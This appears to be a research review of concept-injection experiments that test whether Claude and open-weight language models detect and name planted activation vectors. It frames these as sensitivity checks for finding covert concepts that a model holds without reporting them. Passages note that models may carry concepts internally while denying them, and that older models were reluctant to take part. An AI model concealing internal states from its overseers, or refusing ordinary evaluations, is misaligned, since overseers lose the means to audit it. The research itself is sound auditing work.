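If a sweep finds 80% of planted concepts but only 20% of natural ones, an experimenter who relies on the first figure will report an 8% chance that a covert concept remains, when the correct figure is 27%. Planting several kinds of concept, including faint ones, and reporting the sensitivity for each would show how quickly sensitivity falls as the task gets harder. The experimenter should also keep some planted concepts out of the design phase, because a grid adjusted until it finds every one of them will look more sensitive than it is. The controls closest to covert concepts are natural concepts that the model uses in the tested situation without mentioning them. These are harder to find because each requires independent evidence, such as a removal test, that it is present.

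## Injected concepts in Claude models

An experimenter can plant a concept without any training by injecting its vector, then ask the model whether it detects anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, did this with nine of the company's Claude models, varying both the layer and strength of the injection. Because Lindsey knew which concept, if any, was injected in each trial, the results show how often this kind of test detects a concept that is present. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, reported the injected concept in about one in five trials at its best layer and strength.

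### The protocol

To make a vector for the word "dust", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about dust." and recorded the activation at the last token before the reply. Lindsey then averaged the activations for 100 other words in the same request and subtracted the average:

v_dust = h(dust) − (the average of h over 100 baseline words)

Each concept vector is a difference in means with only one text on the positive side, but the requests share a template, so most of the difference comes from the word itself. The main experiment used 50 of these vectors, for words including trumpets, sadness, volcanoes, algorithms and bread.

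The recipe gives strength a natural unit. At α = 1, the injection adds the whole difference between the model's activations when it is about to discuss dust and when it is about to discuss an average word, and at α = 2 it adds twice that. The injection's size relative to the activation's length can still vary between layers and words.

In the test, the user introduces themselves as a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and explains that half the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and half will be controls. The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The vector is injected at every token from the line break before this question to the end of the reply.

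Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report a detected thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. That report had to come no later than the first mention of the concept word.

The model must claim to detect an injected concept before it mentions the concept, because otherwise it could read its earlier words and infer that something is pushing it. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) recalls an earlier demonstration in which a Claude model, steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge, talked about the bridge incessantly but seemed to recognise this only after seeing its own repeated mentions. If the claim of detection comes first, the text contains no such clue, so the information must have come from the activations.

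Lindsey tested roughly evenly spaced layers from the start of each model to the end, at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each combination of layer and strength had 50 trials, with words drawn at random from the list.

### Where in the grid the reports appear

In Opus 4.1, the success rate peaked at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 were roughly tied. The other models also tended to peak in their second half, though not always as sharply. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used the same question with the open model Gemma3-27B and found a similar pattern, with the most successes at layer 37 of 62 (60% depth) with a strength of 4.

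A 20% success rate in a cell of 50 trials is 10 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. A neighbouring layer with 6 successes would not be reliably worse, so the peak's location is only approximate. The 20% could also be somewhat too high because it comes from the best cell of a sweep. However, Opus 4.1 succeeded in 18% of 50 more trials that Lindsey ran with a slightly different prompt, which suggests that choosing the best cell did not inflate the figure much.

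The results at early layers are probably poor because Lindsey took each vector from the last token before the reply, several tokens after the word itself. In the first few layers, attention has had little opportunity to bring information about the word to that token, so the vector can contain little of the concept. An empty cell at those layers is therefore better evidence of a poor vector than of the model's inability to report a concept injected so early. Lindsey acknowledges that the layer results don't separate these two explanations, since each vector comes from the layer where it is injected. A vector taken from the word's own token might work better at early layers.

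The model most often succeeded in reporting an injected concept when the injection was two to four times as strong as the displacement that occurs when the model is about to discuss the word. At low strengths, it typically denied noticing one. A natural concept at its ordinary level of activity may therefore be too weak for the model to report. The comparison is imperfect because an ordinary concept builds up over many layers, while the injection enters at one layer and stays on at every token.

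### Controls for a meaningless yes

A model that often claimed to detect thoughts would sometimes be right by luck. Lindsey therefore ran 100 trials without an injection, and none of the production models, the versions released to the public, claimed to detect anything. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would get through 100 trials without a false alarm about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3%. Accidental successes must be even rarer, because a success also requires the right word.

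These trials do not rule out that injection disturbs the model in some general way, which might make it less sure of its answers or more inclined to say yes to anything. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is no. Half were factual, such as whether most spiders have six legs, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. Injection did not increase the number of yes answers. At high strengths the replies became incoherent and were neither yes nor no, but this did not happen at strength 2. *Detecting the Disturbance* and other later studies used the same kind of control, although studies such as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) have reopened the question of what a "yes" shows.

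Another possibility is that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about the word, and it claims to detect a thought because that is the easiest way to bring the word up. The 50 extra trials tested this by instructing the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming a detection. The success rate barely changed, which counts against this explanation.

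Lindsey also injected random vectors. They had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors at strength 2 did better at a quarter of that length. Comparing this 9% with the 20% for concept vectors probably understates the gap, because a random vector has no correct name, so claiming to detect a thought was enough for a random-vector trial to count.

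At strength 4, the negatives of the concept vectors were about as effective as the concept vectors themselves. Subtracting the "dust" vector does not produce an opposite of dust, because the vector was computed relative to an average of 100 unrelated words. Opus 4.1 still reported thoughts, naming things such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania" with no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made up these names, but thinks it may still have detected that something was there. If so, noticing an injection and identifying it are separate abilities, and a search that requires the right name will miss cases where the model notices an injection but can't identify it.

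### How trials fail in different parts of the grid

At low strengths, the model usually reports detecting nothing, and its reply contains no sign of the concept. Weak injection may explain some of these cases but not all of them, because some concepts went unreported at strengths that were sufficient for others.

In other trials the model denies detecting an injected thought, but the concept appears in its reply. With the "ocean" vector, Opus 4.1 wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Nothing in the prompt concerned the sea, so the concept clearly reached the output. Lindsey counts this as a failure, but adds that the model may have detected the concept and been kept from saying so by some other tendency, such as an impulse to refuse. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such hidden detection in an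 open model.

When a concept is injected at layers beyond the peak, the model sometimes writes the word before recognising the injection. After an injection of "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything and began to describe its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters". It then broke off, said this was odd, and correctly reported the thought. It could have worked this out by reading what it had just written, so the trial fails the rule that recognition must come before the word. In other late-layer trials, the model mentioned the concept but never recognised it as injected, which fits the general pattern for late injection.

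At high strengths, the injected concept dominates the model's output. Injected with "dust", the model described a faint speck as if it could see one. With "vegetables", it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", apparently losing track of being an AI. Even stronger injections often produce garbled text. Anthropic's summary describes a "sweet spot" between injections too weak to notice and those strong enough to cause hallucination or incoherence.

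The location of the operating window therefore depends partly on how success is defined. The table compares the four criteria with a simple search for the injected word.

| Part of the grid | Typical reply | Meets all four criteria | Word appears in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength | Plain denial | No | No |
| Best layer, strength 2 or 4 | Correct report in about a fifth of trials | In those trials | In those trials, and in some denials |
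| Layers after the peak | Word first, with recognition late or missing | No | Often |
| High strength | Concept takes over, then garbled text | No | Often, until the text breaks down |

A word search has a wider window and would have caught the "ocean" reply. But the word can come straight from the vector, so finding it is weak evidence that the model has any access to its own state. To tell whether a concept is present, an experimenter should record both outcomes and not let a denial override a leak in the same reply.

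### What a denial is worth

Every injection trial contained a concept by construction, yet about 80% of these trials failed at Opus 4.1's best combination of layer and strength. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection, as the prompt states, and that there are no false alarms. Out of 1,000 trials, 500 would contain a concept, and the model would report it in 100 of them. The negative results would be the other 400 injection trials plus the 500 controls. A concept would be present in 400 of these 900 trials, so a negative result would lower the probability of a concept only from 50% to 44%.

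A success is much stronger evidence that a concept is present than a failure is that it is absent. Even if 3% of the controls produced a false success, which is the upper bound for any claim of detection, a success would raise the probability that the concept is present from 50% to 87%.

Asking many times would make up for the low success rate only if the model misses different concepts on different attempts. If every concept had an independent 20% chance of being reported on each attempt, ten attempts would find it at least once in 89% of cases (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if the model always reports a fifth of the concepts and never reports the rest, ten attempts would still find only 20% of them. The design can't separate these possibilities well, because 50 trials with words drawn from a list of 50 give each word about one trial per cell. Some concepts went unreported at strengths that were sufficient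 for others, which suggests that repetition would help less than the 89% figure implies. Running 20 trials on each of a few words would settle the question.

Results also vary by type of concept. Lindsey made 50 vectors for each of five categories and tested them on Opus 4.1 at its best layer and strength 2. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but also had some successes with famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs. This may be partly because the baseline words are mostly concrete nouns, which could make the vectors for abstract nouns longer and so stronger at the same α. Length is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the names of people and countries should also lie far from the baseline average.

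The direction of a vector seems to matter more than its length. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's 2026 follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.5, identified a direction at a given layer for each word in the vocabulary. This direction makes the model more likely to say the word now or later, averaged over a thousand varied texts. The experimenters then split each concept vector, made with Lindsey's recipe, into a part built from 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The first part contained a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length, since variance is proportional to length squared.

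The experimenters scaled both parts to the same length and injected them in a variant of the test. The small part led the model to report the concept nearly as often as a pure word direction did. The remainder led to few reports, even at several times the strength. It had almost no effect when the experimenters held the word directions at their normal values throughout the model, which kept later layers from rebuilding the concept there.

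This may explain why the model didn't report some concepts. If the reportable share differs from word to word, two vectors of equal length can push the model towards a report by very different amounts. A random vector would have almost no reportable share for any particular word, which would help explain why it has to be so long. The result also limits what asking the model can reveal. A probe might read a concept from the remainder, but the model would hardly ever report it, and increasing the strength would not help much.

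These calculations don't apply directly to a concept that nobody injected. Lindsey stresses that injection puts models in a situation that never occurs in training. The vectors may also carry meanings other than the intended word, though replies do reflect that word when the injection is strong enough. A poor vector would make the test look less sensitive than it is. But injections at twice the ordinary displacement or more, combined with a prompt that announces them, probably make the task easier than finding a natural concept.

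The announcement strongly affects how often Opus 4.1 reports an injected concept. Lindsey replaced the whole introduction with the question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" and kept the best layer and strength 2. The share of yes answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but only 2 of 50 replies (4%) seemed to show awareness of the injected concept, compared with about 20% under the full introduction. An experimenter who had tried only the short question could easily have concluded that Opus 4.1 cannot report injected concepts.

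### A different question, a different best layer

Lindsey used the same 50 vectors in a test that did not require the model to judge whether a thought was present. Lindsey injected each vector at the tokens of an unrelated sentence as the model read it, then asked the model, in separate prompts, which word it thought about while reading the sentence and to repeat the sentence. A judging model matched the answer to the first prompt against a list of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. At intermediate strengths, Opus 4.1 could both name the injected word and copy the sentence. It did best at the same layer as before, two-thirds of the way through the model.

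All the models tested did well above chance, including those that seldom passed the detection test. These models could evidently name an injected concept when the question presupposed that there was one, so their poor detection results were not simply due to the concept failing to reach the output. The wording mattered here too, as dropping the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models considerably worse.

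The best injection layer changed when Lindsey asked the model whether it had intended an answer. The model had to name the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but Lindsey wrote the answer for it, for example "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally replied that it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the model's activations on the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Lindsey also injected an unrelated word's vector to check that the effect depended on the match between the vector and the answer.

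The effect was largest slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. The layer at two-thirds depth, which had been best in both other tests, was ineffective. Injecting "bread" later in the text, while the model read the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. An experimenter who had tuned the layer on the detection test and then kept it fixed would have missed the effect, even with the same model and vectors, because the new question depends on different processing. A positive control therefore has to use the question that the experimenter wants to answer, as well as a concept known to be present.

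### Comparing models at their own best cells

Lindsey compared the Claude models by taking each one's score at its best layer and strength. This is reasonable because the models may differ in depth and in the lengths of their vectors, so a setting chosen for Opus 4.1 could put a smaller model outside its operating window and make it look incapable. These scores show how well each model did at the most favourable setting tested, but not how the models compare when injections disturb them equally.

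Luck also inflates the best result among many cells, so small differences between weak models mean little without fresh trials at the chosen cells. A coarse grid can instead understate a model's best result. The strengths double at each step, so a model that responds only around strength 3 would do poorly at both 2 and 4.

To account for false alarms, Lindsey subtracted each model's rate of claimed detections in control trials from its rate of correct identifications. This score is strict because any claimed detection in a control trial counts against the model, but a detection counts in its favour only if the model names the concept correctly. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 scored highest. Among the other models, more capable ones did not reliably score higher.

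Post-training also had a large influence. The purely pretrained models that Lindsey tested generally had high false-alarm rates, and none scored above zero after the subtraction. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which share a production model's pretraining but were further trained to avoid refusals. Some of these often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there. When the Opus 4 variant did so, its most common answers were "apple" and "elephant", neither of which was on the list of 50 words. But the Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 variants correctly reported injected concepts considerably more often than they raised false alarms.

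Some older production models were reluctant to take part in such exercises, and helpful-only variants, which are trained to avoid refusals, did better. A low score at a model's best combination of layer and strength can therefore reflect unwillingness to answer as well as inability, and changing the layer or strength would not distinguish the two. Comparing a production model with its helpful-only variant helps, provided the variant's false alarms are counted too.

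Choosing the best layer and strength also requires knowing the right answers. Lindsey could pick the combination at which the model correctly named the most injected words. Someone looking for an unknown natural concept can't score answers this way, so they must reuse a setting chosen for injected concepts, which may not suit the natural one. A 20% success rate at the best setting therefore probably overestimates how often the same question would succeed in such a search.

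## Open-weight replications and the meaning of a yes

Lindsey ran the injection tests on Claude models, which outsiders cannot steer. Other researchers have repeated them on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and many of these models also say yes when asked whether they detect an injected thought. Researchers dispute what the yes means. The model could be reporting the injection, or the injection could make it more likely to say yes to any question.

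### Two large grids

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. In Qwen3-235B they tested 15 layers, from 20 to 90, at five strengths from 3.5 to 6. In Llama 3.1 405B they tested eight layers over the same range, at nine strengths from 3 to 11. Because Qwen has 94 layers and Llama has 126, layer 90 is almost at the end of Qwen but 71% of the way through Llama.

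Each cell had one trial per concept. Lindsey had counted a success only when the model both claimed a detection and named the concept, but Lederman and Mahowald scored the two separately. These are the lowest and highest rates at any layer, averaged over strengths:

| Model | Claims a detection | Names the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% (layer 80) to 53.9% (layer 30) | 1.3% (layer 80) to 13.9% (layer 70) |
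| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% (layer 70) to 31.7% (layer 30) | 0.7% (layer 80) to 12.9% (layer 30) |

In Qwen, detection peaked about a third of the way through the model and correct naming about three-quarters of the way. Naming at layer 30 can't have exceeded 13.9%, so at most about a quarter of the yes answers there included the right word. In Llama, both peaked at layer 30.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a similar split between detection and naming in Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts. Detection peaked at middle layers. To measure naming separately, they began the model's reply with a claim of detection and let the model fill in the concept. This forced naming improved towards the late layers, where a vector most directly makes words for its concept more likely. Forced naming also improved as strength rose, while detection declined at high strengths.

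Averages over strength hide much of this. No layer of Llama reached 25% detection at strengths 3 to 6, and at strength 11 the text almost completely broke down at late layers. Lederman and Mahowald therefore averaged only strengths 7 to 10, where at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer and detection reached 25% at some layer. Because they chose the strengths partly by detection rate, the average overstates how often Llama reports an injection at an arbitrary strength. The rates also cover only coherent replies. At a layer and strength with 5% coherence, the rate is based on about 41 of 821 replies, perhaps those for the concepts that disrupted the model least.

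### Does injection push every answer towards yes?

A model normally answers no to both "Do you detect an injected thought?" and "Is the Earth flat?" If injection pushes both answers towards yes by the same amount, a yes to the first question is not evidence of detection. Victor Godet raised this objection in a 2025 blog post, *Introspection or confusion?* In Mistral-22B, the shift towards yes varied with layer and strength in the same way for the detection question and a control question.

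In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues injected a vector into Llama-3.1-8B at the tokens of one sentence, asked whether the model had detected a thought there, and subtracted the logit of "NO" from the logit of "YES". They then repeated the injections with factual questions whose answer is no. At layer 0 with strength α = 5, injection raised the difference by 3.19 for the detection question and 3.22 for the factual ones. Across all 40 combinations of 8 layers and 5 strengths, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same result for the same model, layers and strengths.

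Averaged over strengths, injections from layer 8 onwards moved the answers to both questions slightly towards "NO". Even at layer 0 with α = 5, the model preferred "NO" on average, because the difference had started at −3.96. The 97.3% detection accuracy for that cell comes from adjusting for this starting preference. All the vectors had the same length, so deeper injections were probably weaker relative to the residual stream. The experiment shows no specific detection in this model at these settings, but stronger late injections might behave differently.

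In the blog post *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan made the same comparison in 14 open models, using 50 concepts, seven depths from 14% to 100% and five strengths from 3.5 to 6. Sridharan subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The mean difference was 0.013 logits (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16), but individual models varied widely, with scores of +4.14 in Qwen-1.7B, +3.27 in Llama-3B, −2.79 in OLMo-7B and −2.83 in Qwen-32B. A specific effect could exist in some models, although the large negative scores show that answers to the two kinds of question can also shift by different amounts for reasons unrelated to detection. The range of strengths is another limitation, because Llama 405B, which mostly missed injections at strengths 3 to 6, would have looked insensitive at the strengths tested.

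Sridharan proposes that injection makes the model less certain. Its answers moved towards yes on questions where it had firmly answered no, and often towards no on questions such as "Is the Earth round?" Some models did not follow this pattern on average, but across individual questions the starting difference between yes and no predicted the shift well.

### Replies and harder controls

Those who think detection is specific cite the lack of false positives. Lederman and Mahowald found none in 30 unsteered trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama, though samples this small are compatible with true rates of up to about 10% and 6%. Macar and colleagues found none under three prompt wordings, one of which told the model to be conservative, but found some when the prompt hinted at what an injection is like or didn't mention injections. Trials without an injection can't rule out a general shift caused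 by injection itself, so Lindsey also asked control questions during injection.

Lederman and Mahowald repeated that control with 20 questions, injecting ten concepts at 15 layers and five strengths, for 15,000 trials per model. For nearly all the questions that a model answered "no" without steering, it answered "yes" in fewer than 3% of steered trials. The exceptions were "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" in Qwen (22.7%) and "Do snakes have eyelids?" in Llama (11.2%).

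Sridharan objects that counting answers can hide a shift in logits that is the same for every question. Suppose injection adds 3 to the yes-minus-no logit difference on each question. If the detection question starts at −2, the probability of yes rises from 12% to 73%. If the control question "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −8, the probability rises only from 0.03% to 0.7%, so the control seems unaffected. In Lederman and Mahowald's two models, however, injection mostly left the ratio of yes to no on control questions at or below its usual level, as measured with the logit lens.

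The models did worse on controls worded like the detection prompt. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half the trials, then asked whether he was doing so. With injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said yes in 16% of coherent replies. In a similar test at the same setting, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time. Both rates were below the detection rate at that setting, so the framing probably explains some, but not all, of the yes answers to the detection prompt.

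Lederman and Mahowald also steered Qwen while asking it whether another model, shown in a transcript, had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about the other model about as often as it did about itself. The two rates differed mainly at layers 20 to 35 with strengths 5 and 6, so averaging over strengths would obscure the difference. They first took this difference as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state, but lost confidence in that interpretation when long prompts about Qwen itself also produced few yes answers.

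Macar and colleagues tested whether detection depends on a single "yes" direction in the activations. If it did, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger a detection. They took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected relatively often and steered in each direction along the difference between the two concepts. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered a detection. This is evidence against a single "yes" direction, but it fits Sridharan's account, in which a disturbance in any direction can weaken a confident no.

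Whether answers to control questions shift also depends on strength. In one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, these answers are stable at a coefficient of 20, but at 500 the model outputs yes half the time on both control and detection questions. A sweep therefore needs control questions in every cell, because answers that are stable at one strength may shift at another.

### Asking where the injection is

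A general shift towards yes can produce every correct answer on injected trials, but it cannot tell the model which of ten sentences received the injection. Suppose the model's score for answering "sentence j" is

score(j) = b(j) + s + e(j)

Here b(j) is the model's usual preference for position j, s is a shift that injection adds equally to all ten answers, and e(j) is an extra amount that is nonzero only for the injected sentence. Because s is equal across answers, it does not affect which one scores highest. Moving the injection through all ten positions evens out b(j). Accuracy reliably above 10% then requires a positive e(j), so the answer must depend on where the injection was.

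Hahami and colleagues gave this test to Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose yes answers they had attributed to a general shift. They injected a concept into one of ten neutral sentences and began the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". At layer 2 with α = 5, the model picked the right sentence 88% of the time. Accuracy was 76% at layer 3 at the same strength, and at or below chance from layer 11 on. If the errors were spread evenly, the model's answers at 88% accuracy carry about 2.4 bits of information about the injection, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit.

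In another test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. At layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7, and 73% for 2 and 6, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy averaged 47% across layers 15 to 30. At early layers, the model's answers therefore depend on a disturbance's strength as well as its location.

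A simpler version with five sentences supports the explanation that late injections leave too few layers for further processing. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention to the injected sentence more than to any other. But the logit lens recovered the right answer in only 28% of cases at layer 4, rising to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

An injection might instead make the model choose the injected sentence whatever the question. Godet tested this in *Introspection via localization* by keeping the protocol but asking "Which sentence do you prefer?" The model then chose the injected sentence no more often than chance. On the original question, the model could still be picking whichever sentence seems odd. One could test that by making a sentence odd without steering it, for example by adding typos or translating it into French.

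In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models located injections among ten positions better than chance, even when the position labels were shuffled. They scored below chance when the injected vector was a random direction of the same length, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain their success. Accuracy was also low when the concept word appeared in the text without an injection. The study used only the 300 concepts that did best in calibration, so typical concepts may be harder to locate.

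Asking a model to locate an injection implies that there is one, so it doesn't test whether the model would report it unprompted. Godet suggests that models may be able to locate an injection but be unwilling to say that they detect one. Allowing the answer "none" on trials without an injection tests locating and reporting together. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* does this and finds that accuracy on both kinds of trial depends substantially on how the positions are labelled.

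Asking the model to choose among concepts also avoids a general bias towards "yes", but an "oceans" vector can directly prompt the word "oceans", while it has no such link to an answer like "sentence 4". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reduce this problem by steering only while the model processes the first turn of the conversation, so the injection can affect later answers only through what the model stored during that turn. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports that their model struggled to name the concept unaided but could pick it from a list of options. Information about the concept had therefore survived, though this does not show that the model used it to detect the injection.

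### Injected or merely unusual

A model could also notice that something is unusual without being able to tell an altered activation from a strange prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding "gaslight" trials, which didn't alter the activations directly but used about twenty sentences to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up constantly. In one version of the test, the model answered 1 for no injection or 2 for an injection, and the other version added prompt manipulation as a third option. They searched over layers and strengths separately for each version and model, and reported the combination with the most accurate detection.

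With two options, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B showed Lindsey's pattern of few false positives and a fair number of detections, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on none of the control trials, 11% of injected trials and 49% of gaslight trials.

The third option did not solve the problem. Llama-3.1-70B did little better than chance with the main prompt, and Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. With a more conversational prompt, Llama called injected trials injections 40% of the time and prompt manipulations 38% of the time. It called gaslight trials injections only 17% of the time. If all three types of trial were equally common, its "injection" answers would still be right 58% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

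Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the two-option test does not show that a model monitors its own activations, though they leave open whether models have the ability. The distinction matters less to someone searching for an active concept. A gaslight prompt probably activates the concept, so a model that names it is wrong about the injection but right about the concept. However, the model could have taken the name from the prompt.

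### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 75% were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong name, at 21%. Wrong names tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts, as if the model were defaulting to a typical noun. In a selected set of cells, wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for layer 35.

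They also compared steering throughout with steering that stopped at the end of the prompt. Stopping early barely changed Qwen's detection rate, but the model mentioned the right concept far less often for injections from layer 50 onwards. This suggests that the vector had been supplying the word while the model wrote. Mentions did not differ significantly for layers 20 to 40, so continued steering cannot explain correct names at those layers, and some information about the concept must have survived from the prompt.

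Another experiment replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the concept word, for example "Bread." This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. The larger gain in naming is expected because the answer was now in the text. Without an injection, the stray word never led either model to claim a detection, so a small oddity in the conversation was not enough to produce a yes.

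Sridharan tested whether a yes depends on the injected concept by injecting one concept and asking about another, such as injecting "masquerades" and asking about "oceans". None of the 14 models shifted significantly more towards yes when the injected concept matched the one in the question. This could reflect either a general loss of certainty or a real ability to notice disturbances without identifying them.

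Noticing an injection without naming it therefore does not count as finding the concept. It shows that the disturbance affected the answer, but an experimenter who didn't already know what was injected would learn almost nothing about the content. A correct name is better evidence, especially if the model rarely gives that name when something else is injected. By this standard, "apple" from Qwen is nearly worthless, while "trumpets" would be informative. Even a reliable ability to notice disturbances may not help with natural concepts, because a covert concept acquired in training may be part of the model's normal processing and cause no disturbance.

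## Concepts present inside the model and missing from its answer

When a model answers "no" after an injection, the concept may have faded before it could affect the answer, or it may still be present in the activations. The reply alone doesn't show which. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open 64-layer model built for programming, and found a strong "yes" a few layers before the output, even though the model was about to output "no".

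### A "yes" that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered the model only during the first user message and the reply to it, at layers 21 to 42 and strength 20. They had chosen the text of both messages in advance, so the injection could not change it. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, and started its answer for it with "The answer is". The injection could affect the next word only through the cache, which stores the vectors that attention retrieves from earlier tokens.

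The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. An experimenter who only sampled replies would need about 39,000 with an injection and 39,000 without for a good chance of noticing this difference, and one who ran a few hundred trials would report no effect.

The logit lens gave a very different result when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied it at each layer and added up the probabilities of all forms of "yes", including the Chinese one. Runs with and without an injection began to differ only around layer 48, several layers after the last injected one. The gap was widest between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% in runs with an injection. The gap then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

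The lens decodes an intermediate activation as if it were final, and the remaining layers may normally correct it, so the 100% shouldn't be taken as a firm belief that the model later abandons. The gap between the two kinds of run is more reliable because the same lens was applied to both. It shows that the model's activations carried information about the injection that was almost entirely missing from its output.

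Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three reasons for the late fading but tested none of them. Post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in the pretraining text, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default.

They did test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Over 16 prompts, random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. The probability also hardly changed for questions with clear factual answers, but it changed by up to 25.8 points for questions about common misconceptions, so the dispute over a general bias towards "yes" remains partly open.

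### Measuring what survives in bits

A "yes" doesn't show which concept the experimenters injected, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked for the right number. They shuffled the list between trials and used the logit lens to read the probability of each digit. They then dropped the "no injection" option and rescaled the remaining probabilities, to see which concept ranked highest even when the model gave "no injection" a high probability.

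They summarised the results as mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among nine takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If X is the injected concept and Y is the model's choice, then

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the model's choice when the injected concept is unknown, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. If the injection has no effect on the choice, the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is zero. If the model always chooses correctly, H(Y | X) is zero and the mutual information is 3.17 bits.

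With the plain question, mutual information at layer 62 was 0.61 bits, equivalent to narrowing nine candidates to about six. It rose to 1.05 bits (about four candidates) when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection. The highest value among 24 prompts was 1.66 bits (about three candidates). That value may be somewhat too high because it was the best of 24, but even the worst prompt gave 0.52 bits.

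An average of this kind conceals large differences between concepts. These are some of the results with the explanatory document:

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average over all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"Programming" scores almost perfectly, but partly because the model often chooses it whatever concept is injected. The model chooses "love" less often, so that answer is better evidence when it appears. The model chose "death" less often when "death" was injected than it did on average.

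The prompt with the highest mutual information asked in poetic language whether anything was "echoing" and included a text about human introspection. It led the model to identify "death" 89% of the time. An experimenter who had used only the explanatory document would have concluded that almost nothing of "death" survived, even though the injection was the same. The model never identified "cats" or "bread", even with the best prompt. The "cat" vector worked, because the model talked about cats when the experimenters left the vector on during writing, so the failure lies somewhere between the injection and the reading at layer 62.

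Under the prompt that gave 1.66 bits, the model's yes-or-no answers distinguished injected runs from uninjected ones no better than chance, even though its activations contained half of the information needed to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. Recognition matters for claims about introspection, but the activations only need to carry a concept for it to count as covert.

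### A null that depends on the prompt

The explanatory document describes how information flows through the cache and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Adding it to the prompt raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% after an injection, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% without an injection. Meaningless Latin filler of the same length had little effect with this wording, so the added length doesn't explain the improvement. A poetic text about what captures attention raised false alarms to 47%, and injection then made "yes" less likely.

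Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared prompts by balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model says "yes" after an injection and how often it says "no" without one. Chance is 50%. Their original wording scored between 42% and 70%, depending on the accompanying document. Asking "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" worked better, scoring 68% without a document and between 72% with the least effective document and 84% with the Latin filler.

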